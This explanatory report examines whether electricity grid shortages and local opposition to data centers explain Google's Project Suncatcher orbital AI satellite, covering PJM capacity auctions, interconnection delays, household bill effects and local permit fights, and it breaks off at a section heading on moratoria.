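# Electricity supply and local opposition as reasons for Google's plan to put AI computing in orbit

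## Project Suncatcher and the pressures reporters connected to it

Project Suncatcher is Google's research project to test whether it can run artificial intelligence on solar-powered satellites. Google announced the project in November 2025 and launched a first test satellite on 1 October 2026. The company calls the project a "moonshot", a word it also uses for its work on self-driving cars and quantum computing. Reporters who covered the launch often also mentioned that electricity grids have too little capacity for the growth of AI and that residents are organizing to keep data centers away from their towns.

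### What Google wants to put in orbit

A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores data and runs software, including AI models. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the computing usually happens in a data center far away. AI work needs specialized chips, and Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The chips do two jobs, training and inference. Training builds a model and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference runs a finished model to answer questions, and a single chip can sometimes handle it.

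Both jobs take a lot of electricity. A medium-sized data center can use as much as about 16,500 homes, according to Fortune (2025), and the larger ones use as much as a small city. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so the medium-sized data center uses about 20 megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

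Google's design would replace the data center building with a group of satellites. Travis Beals, the Google senior director who leads the project, described it in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), on the day of the unveiling. The solar-powered satellites would carry TPUs and exchange data through "free-space optical links", which are laser beams sent through open space instead of glass fiber. Chips that share a large job have to pass data to each other constantly, so a cluster of satellites can work as one computer only if the links between them are very fast. This requires flying the satellites close together without letting them collide. The proposal that Google unveiled had 81 satellites in one cluster.

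A sun-synchronous orbit keeps a fixed angle to the Sun all year. In its dawn–dusk form, the satellite follows the line between day and night on the ground below, so Earth's shadow almost never falls on its panels. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s Project Suncatcher* identifies this as the likely orbit and notes that near-constant sunlight also reduces the need for heavy batteries. According to Beals, a solar panel in the right orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, because it avoids night and weather.

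Cooling is harder in orbit, though. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which data centers on Earth remove with moving air or water, but a satellite in a vacuum can only radiate it away. Google's design so far uses heat pipes to carry the heat from the chips to radiator panels, which are among the heaviest parts of the test satellite.

### From radiation tests to a satellite in orbit

Google began testing its chips for space in February 2025, before the public heard about the project. A team took them to the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory in Davis, California, where a particle accelerator exposed them to about as much radiation as they would receive in five years in space. Google later repeated some of the tests after finding that its first setup had shielded the chips more than a satellite would. The February date comes from a New York Times report of 24 September 2026, which Maxwell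 (2026) summarized in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* for the San Francisco news site SFist.

Google announced the project on 4 November 2025 and released a preprint on the satellite design and the radiation results. At the time, it planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with Planet, which builds and operates imaging satellites. In April 2026, Rogelberg (2026) still gave 2027 in Fortune as chief executive Sundar Pichai's date for a first prototype.

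*Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) announced on 24 September 2026 that a smaller test, with a single satellite, would fly first, the following week. *Google’s first prototype satellite is going up* (Korolov, 2026), in the trade publication Network World, reported that the chips had already passed vibration, radiation and thermal vacuum tests on the ground, and that Google wanted data it could get only in space. A SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launched the satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) identified the flight as Transporter-18, a rideshare mission, in which many customers' satellites share one rocket.

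The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and consists of four TPUs inside a ready-made Planet spacecraft. Google hopes to operate it for a year. In NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Beals called it "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space at all. The team spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems before it could try the chips.

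On 30 October Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, reported what he called the "Hello World" milestone, named after the simple program that programmers traditionally run first to test a system. As the satellite passed over a ground station, Google sent it a prompt asking for a haiku. The onboard copy of Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, wrote one, and the satellite sent it back while crossing Svalbard in Norway. Google described this as the first AI response in orbit from a data-center-class TPU. That claim applies only to TPUs, which are Google's own AI chips, because the startup Starcloud had already run a Google model in space on an Nvidia chip, on a spacecraft it launched in November 2025.

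The latest account of the satellite's condition is from 1 November, when Stanciuc (2026), in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, relayed a Google spokesperson's statement that it was working normally. The satellite generates at most one kilowatt, less than the average American home uses, so it can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, for about 20 minutes. At the time of the launch, NPR and SFist gave the limit as 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Power and heat may both limit the running time. The prototype ran its model on stored solar energy, according to a member of the Gemma team, so it does not yet show that the system can work with little use of batteries, as Google wants the full design to do.

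Google will now monitor how heat and radiation affect the chips. Radiation can flip individual bits in a chip's memory and silently corrupt data. The ground tests suggested about one error per million operations in typical inference, which is tolerable for answering questions but not for a training run across thousands of chips. If the chips hold up, two linked satellites will follow in 2027, with more power and the laser links that the whole design depends on. Google expects later satellites to carry dozens of TPUs each and is considering a custom satellite roughly as long as a soccer field.

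### What reporters said about pressures on Earth

Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that maintaining and repairing a data center becomes ten or perhaps a hundred times as costly and complex in orbit, "and so there has to be a big payoff". In most of the coverage, reporters looked for that payoff in the problems with data centers on the ground.

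Reporters connected Project Suncatcher to the problems facing data centers on the ground in three ways, sometimes within one sentence. Often they gave the problems as background, noting that Google is launching a satellite while people are fighting data centers. Sometimes they presented the problems as a motive, saying that Google is launching the satellite because of them. And sometimes they predicted a benefit, that computing in orbit would avoid the problems whatever Google's reasons were. Only a claim about motive explains Google's decision. A company could go to orbit purely for the sunlight and still avoid a few hostile zoning hearings. It could also go there to escape the hearings and then face new objections to computing in orbit.

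Local opposition appears in the coverage mostly as background. CNN's launch-day report, *Google is firing the first salvo in a brewing race* (Wattles, 2026), opens with rural communities across the United States that "wage intensifying battles" to keep AI data centers out. The sentence begins with "As", which puts the battles and the launch in the same period but leaves open whether one led to the other. The headline points to a different explanation, competition. SpaceX has said that it expects to start deploying AI computing satellites as early as 2028, and Blue Origin has plans of its own.

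SFist used the same construction. Maxwell wrote that the launch comes "as the tech industry faces growing opposition to data centers on Earth", and she traced that opposition to the facilities' enormous demand for electricity and, in some cases, for cooling water. Her account combines two separate pressures. A grid without spare capacity will delay a data center even if every neighbor welcomes it, while local opposition, including opposition over electricity use, can stop a project that has all the power it needs.

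NPR also starts with timing, reporting that Google is pursuing computing in orbit "at a time when" opposition to power-hungry data centers is growing. On that growing opposition, NPR links to its own report from ten days earlier, *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026), which describes a debate that has divided American communities "with striking speed" and cuts across party lines.

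Local opposition has forced developers to make large concessions. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary agreed in June 2026 to shrink his AI data center project after the president of the state Senate demanded a 75% cut in its footprint (Wehner, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary says Utah AI data center project will shrink*). By August the plan had gone from 9 GW to 1 GW (Dina, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ his giant Utah data centre plan*). But this is O'Leary's project, not Google's. The dispute shows what kind of reception data centers now get, as does an opinion poll such as the University of Massachusetts Amherst's, but neither can show what Google's managers had in mind. Maxwell and Korolov mention neither the dispute nor the poll in their reports on the launch.

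Several reporters gave electricity as a reason for the project, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. On the day of the unveiling, SiliconANGLE's *Google to launch satellites equipped with its TPU AI chips in 2027* (2025) reported that one of the main motivations was that solar panels generate far more power in space. Rogelberg wrote that the goal was to find more efficient ways to power "energy-guzzling data centers". Both articles describe an attraction of orbit without saying that Google could not get enough electricity on Earth. Google might want better solar power even if every grid had capacity to spare.

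Reuters' *Google Plans First Test of AI Chips in Space Under Project Suncatcher* (2026) describes companies that aim to "sidestep terrestrial constraints on electricity supplies". This is probably the clearest statement in the coverage that a lack of power is pushing companies into space. That sentence names SpaceX and Starcloud, while the one before it describes Google's project as a research effort to explore whether space could host AI computing on a large scale. Google may have the same motive, but Reuters did not attribute it to Google by name.

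The New York Times came close to the same claim some months earlier. Tan and Mac (2026), in *Even the Sky May Not Be the Limit for A.I. Data Centers*, wrote that leaders in AI and space were increasingly worried that data centers would "eventually require more energy and land than are available on Earth", and gave Suncatcher as an example of the response. This worry is about the future, and a company could sincerely hold it while having no trouble connecting its data centers today. Maxwell took mostly engineering details from the newspaper's later article of 24 September: the radiation tests, the cooling, and the plan for more than 80 satellites in formation.

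Korolov presents a benefit of the project as a motive for it. She writes that its goal is to use the unlimited sunlight of space and minimize "the impact of data centers here on Earth". In November 2025, Beals described this as a property of the approach, which he said has "tremendous potential for scale" and also reduces the burden on resources on the ground. He was describing what orbital computing would do if it worked, not claiming that Google started the project to spare those resources, still less that it did so because residents complained.

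Some coverage did not connect the project to these pressures. The summary line of Engadget's report, *Google is sending a teensy-tiny AI data center to space* (Bonk, 2026), describes the launch simply as an experiment to see how the chips hold up in a vacuum.

NPR described orbit as a place with "virtually unlimited free energy and no protesters". The phrase is NPR's own, not a quotation from anyone at Google. It describes orbit, and could be true even if Beals had never considered protesters. In the same report, Beals described the project as a search for the best way to use solar power for AI.

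Even as a prediction, the line needs qualifying. Sunlight is free, but solar panels and the rockets that launch them are not. Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors, but people on the ground can still object to launches and satellites. Towns would benefit only if computing actually moved off the ground, and Beals does not expect data centers in space to replace those on Earth any time soon. Meanwhile, Google is spending heavily on Earth. Pichai said in May 2026 that demand for the company's AI services exceeded supply, and he expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, more than six times the figure for 2022.

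### The two causal claims

This coverage suggests that trouble getting electricity on Earth may have changed whether, when or how fast Google pursued Suncatcher, and that organized opposition from residents and local officials may have done the same. Either claim could be true without the other. A pressure that changed none of those things is only background, however bad it has become for the industry.

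The dates limit what either pressure can explain. Google was testing TPUs in a radiation beam by February 2025, so a pressure that built up only in 2026 cannot be why the project began. It could still be why Google hurried. The plan changed from two satellites by early 2027 to one in October 2026, in a ready-made spacecraft. Maxwell reports that Google sped up its timeline but gives no reason.

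## How data centers strain electricity grids

A company that wants to power a data center from the grid can face three kinds of shortage. The region may not generate enough electricity over the year, which analysts measure in terawatt-hours (TWh), or billions of kilowatt-hours. It may have too few power plants for the few hours when demand peaks, a gap that planners measure in megawatts. Or the utility may need years to build the lines and substations that connect the site. Press reports usually call any of these a power shortage, but the differences matter to Google because it can solve some of these problems with money much faster than others.

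### From a connection request to a shortage

A developer begins by asking the local utility for a connection of, say, 300 MW. The utility's engineers add that load to a computer model of the grid and look for lines or transformers that would overload on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year, including when another piece of equipment has already failed. If they find any, they list the upgrades needed: a new substation, heavier wires, sometimes a long-distance line. The developer and the utility then agree on who pays, and construction begins. These upgrades only deliver the power, so the region also needs enough power plants to meet the higher peak, and each new plant goes through its own queue of requests and studies. The industry calls this process interconnection, for both electricity users and power plants.

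The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data center takes two to three years to build, while a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. National figures on waiting times are scarce because each utility keeps its own list of requests for power. But Dominion Energy, which serves the huge cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new ones could wait up to seven years for power.

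Dominion's territory is part of PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. To get full service there, a large data center would probably have to wait until every upgrade needed to supply it reliably is complete, according to *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, a guide for developers by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

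New power plants have also been slow to arrive. In December 2024, Pennsylvania complained to federal regulators that PJM had a backlog of 3,300 projects and that even its reforms would bring little new supply before 2029 or 2030, POWER Magazine reported. PJM (2025) attributes much of the delay to permits, supply chains and changing project economics. In July 2025, it counted more than 46,000 MW of plants that it had approved but developers had not built. Alongside its orbital plan, Google is trying to shorten the queue through Tapestry, a project that applies AI to the grid and is working with PJM to speed up PJM's studies.

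When electricity demand grows faster than power lines and plants are added, the utility can make a data center wait for a connection. If it connects the data center anyway, generating capacity at peak demand becomes scarce and more expensive. If the higher price does not attract enough new plants, reserves shrink and grid reliability organizations issue warnings.

In January 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, projected that summer peak demand would grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in its previous assessment. It projected growth of 245 GW in winter peak demand, according to POWER Magazine. Hale (2025) reported for S&P Global that NERC expected peak demand to rise by 20.2 GW in the winter of 2025–26, more than twice the new capacity it expected.

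Foley & Lardner's *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print* notes that several regions lowered their forecasts in NERC's 2026 assessment because large users were connecting more slowly than they had requested. Total peak demand still came out more than 11 GW above the 2025 projections. A data center draws no power while it waits for a connection, so these delays help preserve reserves for other customers.

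### How much electricity data centers use

Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. They expect 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The research institute EPRI gives a similar range of 9% to 17% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

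The Berkeley researchers took sales data and forecasts for servers and AI chips, estimated how much power each draws, and added the power used by cooling and other equipment. They did not model whether the grid could supply this power, so the 11.8% figure is based on the assumption that every chip will be installed in a data center with electricity. They also assumed that all custom AI chips, including Google's TPUs, end up in the United States, because they had no data on how many go abroad. The International Energy Agency used a broadly similar method in early 2025 and got about 430 TWh for 2030, a third less than the Berkeley forecast. Forecasts of chip sales changed a lot between the two studies.

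Even at 649 TWh, data centers would cause only about a third of the growth in US electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Their share of the growth is much larger in some regions. *The Next Decade in PJM*, by Synapse Energy Economics, reports that data centers account for 94% of the 32 GW rise in summer peak demand that PJM forecast in 2025 for the same six years.

Data centers need more grid connection capacity than their average power use. If they used 649 TWh at a steady rate through all 8,760 hours of the year, they would draw about 74 GW. But Smith and colleagues use an estimate that a data center draws, on average, only about half of what its connection allows, because operators want backup and room for maintenance. At that rate, data centers would need 148 GW of connections by 2030, which means adding 17.4 GW every year.

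### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM buys capacity, which means it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. This payment is separate from what the plants earn for the energy they produce. PJM forecasts the peak for a delivery year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Unless local bottlenecks split the market, every plant it accepts gets the same price. An old nuclear reactor is paid as much per megawatt as a new gas turbine, so a modest shortage can raise the price paid to every accepted plant.

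The prices and reserves below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column shows how much data centers added to the cost of each auction, as estimated by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Reserve (target) | Price × capacity bought | Added by data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 19.8% (16.1%) | $10.9 billion | – |
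| 2019/20 | $100.00 | 22.4% (16.0%) | $7.0 billion | – |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | 23.3% (15.5%) | $7.0 billion | – |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | 21.5% (14.7%) | $9.3 billion | – |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 19.9% (14.9%) | $3.9 billion | – |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 20.3% (14.9%) | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% (17.7%) | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% (17.8%) | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
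| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% (18.6%) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% (20.0%) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% (20.0%) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The price rose ninefold in the auction PJM held in July 2024 for 2025/26. It has changed little since the following auction because of a price cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. This April, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, extended the cap into 2030 (Camacho, 2026, *FERC extends PJM electricity price cap into 2030*). The last three auctions all ended at the cap. Without it, the price for 2027/28 would have been $523, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*. So the price fell slightly in the latest auction because the cap was lower, even though the shortage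 got slightly worse.

That auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which is meant to keep supply from falling short of demand more than once in ten years. PJM (2026) explained that missing the requirement means slimmer reserves and more risk, but not necessarily blackouts. Part of the gap comes from the rise in the reserve target from 17.7% to 20% since 2024/25. There has also been little new supply, with only 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought coming from new plants or expansions of existing ones.

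High prices should attract builders but so far mostly haven't. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), which New Jersey published in August, attributes this to obstacles outside the market and to investors' reluctance to commit when they cannot tell how many data centers will actually be built or how PJM will change its rules. The price cap probably also discourages investment, as PJM itself acknowledges a cap can do.

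### How much of the rise data centers caused

The market monitor estimates the effect of data centers by comparing the actual cost of each auction with what it would have been without them. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total at $29.4 billion over the last four auctions, or 46.2% of their cost. The share fell from 63% in the first of the four to 38% in the latest, even though the data center load in PJM's forecast nearly tripled, from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW. The price cap probably explains the decline, because more data centers cannot raise the price once it reaches the cap. Monitoring Analytics (2026) says that its estimates for 2026/27 and 2027/28 would have been higher without the cap.

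Most of the effect on prices came from forecasts of data centers that had not been built. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that these forecasts raised prices by 61% in the 2027/28 auction, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%. The association represents factories that pay these prices, so it has a reason to stress the point. PJM does have to buy for future demand because power plants take time to build. But if the data centers are never built, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

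The Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state offices that represent ratepayers, explained the first jump differently. In 2024 they told FERC that prices had hit records even though supply was adequate, and blamed the auction's design. The table partly supports this, since the reserve for 2025/26 was still above its target when the price rose ninefold. Their argument is much weaker for the last two auctions, in which the reserve fell more than five percentage points short of the target. The monitor, quoted in RTO Insider, said that supply might have become tight eventually without data centers, but slowly enough for the market to react.

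PJM planned a special "backstop" purchase of 6,800 MW to cover the gap between supply and demand. On 3 November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that PJM might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users. If the lower forecasts prove accurate, much of the shortage that PJM announced in July was the result of overestimated demand.

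PJM has scheduled its next regular auction for this month, with a cap of $337.83 and a forecast peak 3.6% higher than in the last one. The market monitor and several state ratepayer advocates want PJM to delay it, arguing that it could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Maryland's ratepayer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, had already raised the issue in an August letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). It pointed to stricter vetting of data center forecasts and to an "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals". Local opposition affects how much electricity supply is needed because PJM does not need to buy capacity for a data center that a county refuses to approve.

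### From the auction to a household's bill

A household that draws 3 kW (0.003 MW) when the whole system peaks has a yearly share of the capacity cost equal to 0.003 MW × the price per MW-day × 365 days. That share is about $32 at the 2024/25 price of $28.92 and $356 at the 2028/29 price of $325, an increase of $27 a month. If data centers caused 38% of the 2028/29 cost, as the monitor estimates, they account for about $136 of the $356.

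Actual bills do not follow this calculation closely. Many utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, and PJM notes that the auction price does not affect their costs for the demand these cover. Utilities that buy at market prices often blend purchases from several years. The auction price also takes effect only when the delivery year begins, which for the latest auction is about two years later. State regulators then decide how a utility divides its costs among homes, shops and factories.

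Capacity made up only 17% of wholesale power costs in PJM in the first half of 2026, and retail bills also cover things like local wires. Wholesale costs were $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up about 50% from $76.16 in the first half of 2025. Energy, the electricity itself, accounted for about 60% of that increase, much of it in a very expensive January, and capacity accounted for about a third. The monitor calculates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through capacity prices, almost 10% of the total wholesale cost. Utility Dive (2026) points out that this leaves out anything data centers added to the price of energy or transmission, so their full effect is probably larger.

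More demand can also push rates down, because a utility spreads its large fixed costs, mainly for wires and power plants, over all the electricity it sells. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs that sells 10 TWh a year has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 2 TWh a year and the utility builds nothing new, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data center adds $300 million a year in fixed costs, the charge rises to 10.8 cents. The charge would stay at 10 cents if the added fixed costs were $200 million a year.

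Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that, between 2019 and 2024, average retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest and rise where it shrank. Applying this finding to the coming years assumes that utilities can still spread the cost of spare plants and wires over more customers, or that new ones cost no more than the old. PJM had spare capacity for most of the study period but no longer does, and its first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025, after the study period ended. The finding is good evidence that growth in demand doesn't have to raise bills, but much weaker evidence of how a gigawatt of new data centers would affect bills in PJM in 2028.

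### Who pays for new lines and plants

A large electricity user traditionally pays for the equipment that serves only its own site. When the utility strengthens the wider network, it usually spreads the cost over all its customers, on the theory that everyone benefits from a stronger grid. This works well enough when a new factory stays for forty years. But if the utility builds for the 500 MW a data center requested, and the data center uses only 200 MW or never opens, the other customers pay for the unused capacity.

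Special tariffs for large users are meant to prevent this. Ohio regulators approved one of the best known, for the utility AEP Ohio, in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. AEP Ohio's list of data center requests then fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW. Evidently, many developers had asked for more power, or in more places, than they were willing to pay for. The terms remain in dispute. In August 2026 Microsoft, which builds data centers itself, complained to FERC that service agreements in Wisconsin failed to protect ratepayers (Howland, 2026, *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*).

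States set retail rates, while FERC has authority over wholesale markets and interstate transmission. Utilities and states mostly handled the connection of large users until October 2025, when the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for users above 20 MW, as FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* records. In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for data centers next to power plants unjust and ordered new ones to speed up connections without shifting costs onto other customers, according to BCLP's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. In June 2026 it widened the effort to all six regional grid operators under its authority, giving them until 17 August to respond on five categories of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*.

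These steps shift costs toward data centers, but how much data centers will pay is still unsettled. For example, FERC approved only part of PJM's backstop purchase in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM had to delay the purchase, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). The market monitor wants to go further and have data centers buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that a shortage they caused would no longer raise the price for everyone else.

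### Whether existing grids can take more

PJM's average load in the first half of 2026 was about 94 GW, while its forecast for the summer peak was 156 GW. Utilities built the grid to meet the peak, so a large part of it sits idle in most hours. A data center that could cut its power use when demand is highest would require few new power plants.

In their 2025 study *Rethinking Load Growth*, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand could fit this way. They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 grid regions that cover about 95% of the US peak. They added a constant new load to each region and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded the highest peak the region already plans for. The regions could take on 76 GW, about a tenth of the national peak, if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, and 126 GW if they gave up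 1%. A cut of 0.25% equals about 22 hours a year at full power, though in practice it would be partial cuts spread over about 85 hours.

The study assumes that data centers can reduce their draw from the grid on request, by pausing work, moving it elsewhere or running batteries and generators, and that today's power plants will stay open and available. It leaves out transmission bottlenecks within each region. A region can have plenty of spare capacity on average while the substation near a building site is full.

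The result still matters for PJM, which needs relief at peak demand far more than it needs extra energy over the year. Its shortfall of 6,831 MW is about a third of the data center load in its forecast. If all those data centers came online and cut their use by about a third in the worst hours, the gap would roughly close without new power plants. PJM is moving in this direction with its "Connect and Manage" plan, under which large new users can connect but must operate flexibly when the grid needs it. Similarly, under FERC's December order, a data center that accepts interruptible service can connect sooner than one that waits for the upgrades required for full service.

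Accepting occasional power cuts in exchange for an earlier grid connection looks like a good trade for an AI company. Idle chips are expensive, but losing a quarter of one percent of the year costs far less than waiting two more years to switch them on. Cuts are easier to manage for training, which can pause, than for a chatbot whose users still expect answers on hot evenings, when electricity demand is high.

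### What AI companies are short of

The shortage of total annual electricity is probably the least urgent of the three for AI companies. Existing power plants could run for more hours outside peak demand, and data centers would not use more than about a sixth of US electricity by 2030 under any forecast cited here.

PJM is short of capacity at peak demand, but that capacity costs little compared with what AI companies spend. At $325 per MW-day, a data center drawing 1 GW at the peak would pay about $119 million a year. Google's planned capital spending for 2026 is more than 1,500 times as much. A price that hurts a household or a factory is therefore unlikely to change where Google puts its chips. The shortage does affect AI companies when grid operators respond by limiting new connections or reserving the right to cut them off.

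The main constraint on data center developers is how quickly they can connect to the grid. The best evidence is that they intend to use on-site power plants, mostly gas, at about a third of planned data centers, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Some may also want to avoid grid charges, but building and running a private power plant is a lot of trouble for a company that could get a grid connection on time. On-site gas plants also bring noise and exhaust to neighbors who may not have wanted the data center in the first place.

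## How local opposition stops or shrinks data centers

Besides power, a data center needs permission from several public bodies, and residents can try to influence each of them. In the United States, cities and counties make most decisions about land, while states issue pollution permits and regulate electricity rates. In a small town, a few council votes can be enough to stop a project.

### Where residents can intervene

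A typical proposal goes through the steps below, though the order varies and some projects skip several of them.

| Step | Who usually decides | What opponents can win |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Landowner and developer | Delay, if owners won't sell or someone disputes the title |
| Rezoning | City council or county board | Refusal or a smaller project |
| Special permit | Planning board or council | Refusal, or conditions on height, noise or water |
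| Tax incentives | City, county or state | A smaller tax break, or none |
| Water and air permits | State environmental agency, local water utility | Delay, or limits on generators and water use |
| Utility hearings | State utility commission | Changes to rates, or to plans for new lines and plants |
| Lawsuits | Judges | Delay, or the loss of an approval |
| Referendums | Voters | A ban, or new hurdles for later projects |
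| Elections | Voters | Officials who will vote no |

Developers often begin with an option, which gives them the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. If the council refuses to rezone the land, they don't have to buy it. Neighbors have little influence over a private sale and may not learn about it until the developer applies to the city.

Rezoning changes the rules on what an owner may build, so elected officials can refuse it for almost any policy reason. A special permit, or conditional use permit, covers a use that the zoning already allows in principle, and the board generally has to judge the application against written criteria. Opponents can still block a permit. The Wisconsin Rapids common council voted 7–0 in October against one for a very large data center at an old paper mill (Conley, 2026, *Wisconsin Rapids common council says ‘no’ to data center permit*). Residents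 had formed a group in April to fight it. The mayor did not oppose all data centers but worried that the city would have to live with a bad one for decades.

Indianapolis's Metropolitan Development Commission voted 6–1 in July 2026 to approve a scaled-back data center campus on the city's east side, despite dozens of protesters outside, according to *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition* (Anderson, 2026).

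A local refusal doesn't always stop a data center. Pennsylvania law generally requires a municipality to allow every lawful kind of land use somewhere within its borders. After East Vincent Township rejected a data center in May 2026, the developer planned to appeal and was already arguing in separate challenges that the township had to allow one somewhere, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In Upper Merion, another Pennsylvania township, the developer Brian O'Neill sued the day before the supervisors turned down his plan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later.

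Opponents also file lawsuits. In July 2026, after protests and legal challenges, the developer QTS abandoned years of work on a plan for 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia, according to Hale. A lawsuit can hurt a developer even before a judge rules, because lenders and customers may not want to commit to a site that could lose its approval.

A data center with local approval may still need state environmental permits. In Vineland, New Jersey, the planning board approved the second phase of a 300 MW project, but a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice believes its power plant still needs a state permit before construction and a certificate to operate. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* also reports that residents are concerned about water. The developers expect to use about 8 million gallons a year, roughly as much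 as 70 American households. That is very little for a project of this size, although most of the demand would come on the hottest days.

State utility commissions decide what a data center pays the utility and whether the utility may build the lines and plants to serve it, but they rarely decide whether the data center can go on a particular site. Residents and consumer advocates can take part in the commissions' cases and win terms such as the minimum payments in Ohio.

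Voters can also restrict data centers through ballot measures. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, they approved a measure that requires a public vote on tax incentives, according to the legislative tracking firm MultiState. By mid-August 2026, voters around the country had decided only four local measures on data centers, according to the election tracker Ballotpedia (2026). By 4 November they had decided 47, and 46 of the results favored tighter controls (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, Newsweek, 2026). Measures tend to reach the ballot where a dispute is already under way, so these results are weak evidence about the average American town.

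The issue seems to have mattered less in contests between candidates. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concluded that concern about data centers probably didn't flip many votes in the November midterms. People who vote against a data center can still choose a member of Congress based on other issues.

### A contested permit in Westfield, Massachusetts

In 2021 the developer Servistar Realties proposed ten data center buildings in Westfield, a city in western Massachusetts. The Westfield News reported that Planning Board members asked about the project's diesel generators and fire protection because the site is near an aquifer, then unanimously approved a special permit. The City Council separately approved a tax agreement worth about $360 million over 40 years. The council then had no further part in the process, but the project still needed a wetlands review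 by the city's Conservation Commission and several state permits, according to the newspaper.

The project then made little progress. The local news site The Shoestring (2025) learned through a public records request that a mailed copy of the permit had come back to the city marked "refused" and that the developers had not been in contact since. They had also never applied for state environmental permits. A pandemic-era extension kept the special permit valid, but Servistar had to obtain a building permit by October 2026 or show good cause for more time.

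In June 2026 Holyoke banned future data centers, ending a plan for a 20 MW facility in a vacant mill. The developer told NEPM that it would not fight the city (*Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium*, 2026). The city council in nearby Westfield adopted a 12-month moratorium, with a final vote on 6 July (The Reminder, *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium*, 2026).

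Servistar asked for a three-year extension of its permit. On 15 September, about a hundred trades workers rallied for the project, and about a dozen residents came to oppose it (Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms*). In October, the Planning Board unanimously refused the extension, citing a lack of good cause (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*).

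It is hard to know how much the opponents contributed to this outcome. In many cities, a developer that left a permit unused for five years would have trouble getting an extension. But the moratorium probably made the refusal much more harmful to Servistar, which could otherwise have submitted a new application straight away.

### What moratoria do

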